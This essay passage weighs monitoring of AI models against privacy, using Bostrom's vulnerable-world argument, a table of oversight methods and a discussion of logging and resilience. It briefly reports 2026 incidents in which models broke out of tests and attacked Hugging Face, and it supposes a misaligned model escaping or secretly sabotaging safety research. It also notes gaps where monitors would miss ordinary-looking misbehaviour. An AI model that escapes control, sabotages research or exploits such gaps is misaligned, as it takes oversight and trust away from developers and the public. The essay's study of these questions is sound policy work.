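The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the strongest argument that some dangers require watching everyone. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed every pane of glass from the world. Threats of punishment would have deterred most people, but a few would have destroyed cities whatever the penalty. To survive, states would have had to catch those few before they acted.

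In his deliberately extreme example of what that might take, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers look at anything suspicious. He suggests that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. He also argues that the system would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only hours or days of warning.

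Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build it. He says his argument is one reason for stronger surveillance, which people must weigh against the risk of tyranny and other considerations he leaves aside. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of him, acknowledges this limit. Bostrom also suggests partial measures to start with, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

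A dangerous model would fit Bostrom's example only if it ran on hardware that people own everywhere. One copy of Large 4 needs about half a million dollars' worth of chips, which are much harder to get than glass and batteries. For models of that size, governments still have hardware they can control, and his partial measure for DNA resembles a world in which a few companies run the strongest models for everyone else. Small models on home graphics cards are closer to his example, but there is little evidence yet that models of that size are dangerous by themselves. If hardware became cheaper, people would gradually be able to run larger models at home too.

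*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a reasonable reply about human attackers, but it doesn't apply to a misaligned model, which could do harm that nobody wanted. On the other hand, the machine's owner would often be horrified to learn what it was running. Bostrom's police have to find people who are hiding, whereas an honest owner would probably run a free checking tool or answer a warning without anyone having to watch them.

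### Four questions

Four questions show how close a method comes to mass surveillance, meaning routine monitoring of a population without suspicion of any individual.

- **Who is watched?** Inspecting twenty chip companies is different from monitoring everyone who uses a chatbot.
- **Does the watcher read content, or only records of use?** A bill shows how much someone used a model, and a transcript shows what they said.
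- **Does the watcher need suspicion of someone in particular?** A search under a warrant has a target, whereas a routine scan covers everybody.
- **Who holds the data?** A record that stays with the customer is harder to abuse than one in a government's database.

The answer to the last question affects how easily a limited system could turn into mass surveillance, but not whether a system counts as mass surveillance. Bostrom uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that a government builds for emergencies and could later use against its own people.

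| Method | Who is watched | Content or records | Suspicion needed? | Who holds the data | Mass surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site detection | Owners of large buildings | Neither; images and power use | No | Governments, researchers | No, unless it extends to the power records of small firms and homes |
| Chip registers | Chip makers, large buyers, data centres | Records of ownership | No | Governments | No |
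| Workload verification | Data centres directly, their users indirectly | Software processes content; inspectors see hashes and verdicts | No; random samples | Data centre owner | Not as designed, but close if inspectors could read the text |
| Customer checks | People and firms that rent chips or sensitive abilities | Records of identity and payment | No | Provider | No for large renters; close to it if every chatbot user must give a name |
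| Reading of user conversations | Everyone who uses the service | Content | Not for a routine scan | Provider, and governments on request | Yes, if routine |
| Inspection of private hardware | Anyone who owns a capable computer | Content, since models sit beside personal files | Depends on the law | Inspectors or police | Yes, if routine; no, with a warrant for a particular machine |

Alexander's argument works best for the methods in the first two rows. They are clearly not mass surveillance on this definition, but neither reveals whether a model is misaligned. Workload verification is the hardest row to judge. Cankaya describes how inspectors might sample the fibre links between data centres at random, and calls this a "panopticon" because the operator can't predict which link they will check. Bostrom's version involves monitoring people, while this one involves monitoring cables that carry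 users' words, so the distinction depends on the sealed computers working as promised.

Customer checks show why the number of people affected matters more than the method. Requiring a company that rents a thousand chips to give its name is ordinary business regulation, but requiring the same of everyone who wants a model's help with a letter would link millions of private conversations to named people, even though the check would not involve reading them.

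Of the methods in the table, only inspecting private hardware directly reaches an open-weight model on someone's own server, and it is also the method most like a house search. Police in a free country can do this with a warrant, but they first need a reason to suspect that machine.

### Can a log record the model without recording people?

Plan A's preference for deleting consumers' conversations is hard to reconcile with the incidents of 2026, which Anthropic and Hugging Face reconstructed from stored records. A company that deletes everything immediately can look for signs of misbehaviour only as it happens, and only for signs that someone thought of in advance.

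Keeping every log also creates risks for users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six AI developers and warns that keeping chat data indefinitely is a security risk. Four of the six appeared to train models on children's chats. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) objects that a chat records a person's thoughts as they occur, yet the law treats the transcript as a company's business record, which governments and courts can obtain. Logs that a company keeps to check its model can therefore also be used as evidence about its customers.

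Most of the conflict disappears when a developer uses its own models internally. Nobody outside the company is talking to them, so the company can keep complete records, including the models' reasoning, without storing customers' words. All the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from internal tests or training. A rule that required full logs of internal agents but let companies delete consumer chats would have preserved the evidence in all of those cases.

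An agent that works for a customer is a harder case. The provider, or whoever runs the agent program, could record the agent's actions and leave out the conversation. The log might list the programs the agent started, the internet addresses it contacted, the passwords it used and any new machines it rented. There is good evidence that such a log would be enough to raise an alarm, though it would be less useful for explaining why something went wrong. Hugging Face had only records of this kind when it detected the July attack, and it misread the agents' motive.

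The log would also contain a good deal about people, because agents act on their behalf. If an agent books an appointment at a cancer clinic, the clinic's address is in the log. Loeb & Loeb warn that patterns of use, as well as the text itself, can endanger privacy. The provider could reduce the problem by recording only unusual actions that few customers' errands involve, such as renting a machine or copying a very large file. But the log would then not record a model misbehaving through ordinary-looking actions.

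Separation fails completely for a chatbot with no tools, because everything it does is in the words it writes to a person. A misaligned chatbot might give slightly dishonest advice, and nobody could check that without reading the advice. Software could read each conversation, keep the few it flagged and delete the rest. In the discussion of Plan A, one defender imagines companies that prove they spy on someone only if a reliable program flags that person for building superintelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That would store very little, but it would still scan everyone's content without grounds for suspicion, and the example again concerns users' behaviour rather than the model's.

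A provider could instead keep a random sample of conversations, which may be what "probabilistic" zero retention means. If a provider keeps 1% of conversations and a model misbehaves in 300 conversations, the chance that the provider has kept at least one of those is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if there is only a single serious incident, there is a 99% chance that the provider hasn't kept it. A customer who has 300 conversations in a year also has about a 95% chance that the provider keeps at least one. Removing names from the sample would help protect customers' privacy, although people often identify themselves in what they write.

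Workload verification can conflict with deleting customers' data to protect their privacy. Cankaya's inspectors can ask for old traffic, so an owner who had deleted a customer's conversation would fail the check. Inspectors could instead choose their samples within minutes and let the owner erase the rest, but then they couldn't go back to the erased traffic after an incident. Strict deletion and later inspection can't both apply to the same chips, which might be one reason Plan A limits the computing that consumers can use privately.

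Bostrom's idea of "structured transparency" is a partial solution. Several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could open the records, and each would see only what it needed. A provider of AI agents might store encrypted logs of their actions, split the key between itself, a court and an outside auditor, and delete the logs after a few months. After a break-in, the three could open the logs of the agents involved. Engineers are working on related tools, such as Cankaya's sealed computers, but Bostrom says that whether such a system would work in practice needs further study. A law that barred prosecutors from using these logs against customers would also help, and wouldn't need new technology.

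### Hardening the targets instead

Kapoor and Narayanan would instead put the effort into *resilience*, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, whatever its source. When worms spread across the early internet and teenagers took down large shopping sites, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, repaired it faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For years, automatic tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have made good use of them because they have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

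For AI, the two want similar help for organisations with weak defences, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of disease outbreaks, and plans for recovering from large cyberattacks. She uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the months or years between a new ability appearing in the best models and reaching everybody, and wants governments to use that time to prepare.

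Most of this does very well on the four questions. A hospital that monitors its own network watches itself, holds its own data and doesn't need to see anyone's conversations. Screening DNA orders means checking customers' purchases, but only those of a small and unusual group. Screening would stop a rogue AI's order as readily as a terrorist's, and it is close to the partial measure that Bostrom proposes from the opposite starting point.

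Resilience measures can also reveal a rogue model. Two of the quickest detections of 2026 came from PyPI's routine checks on everyone's software and Hugging Face's monitoring of its own systems. But neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. This method works only where good defences are already in place.

Both essays are about people who misuse AI, and Toner says hers doesn't cover loss of control. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would be enough in that case.

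Her buffer also depends on the best models staying under control until defenders are ready. OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Defenders outside the company first encountered it during the attack, so they had no time to prepare. A misaligned model that escapes from a leading developer, or acts from inside it, could leave defenders with no buffer. Those who rely on AI to protect their systems might even be running the same model.

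Blocking an attack doesn't stop the attacker either. The model keeps running and can try a less careful organisation, whereas police can at least hope to arrest a human hacker. Some harm might not involve an attack on anyone. An agent working at an AI developer could secretly sabotage research meant to make the next model safer, and stronger defences at hospitals would neither prevent nor reveal it.

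Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They think restrictions would gain only a few months, since open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a government that chose chip rules and neglected hospitals would soon need resilience too, and would be under much more pressure to start reading conversations.
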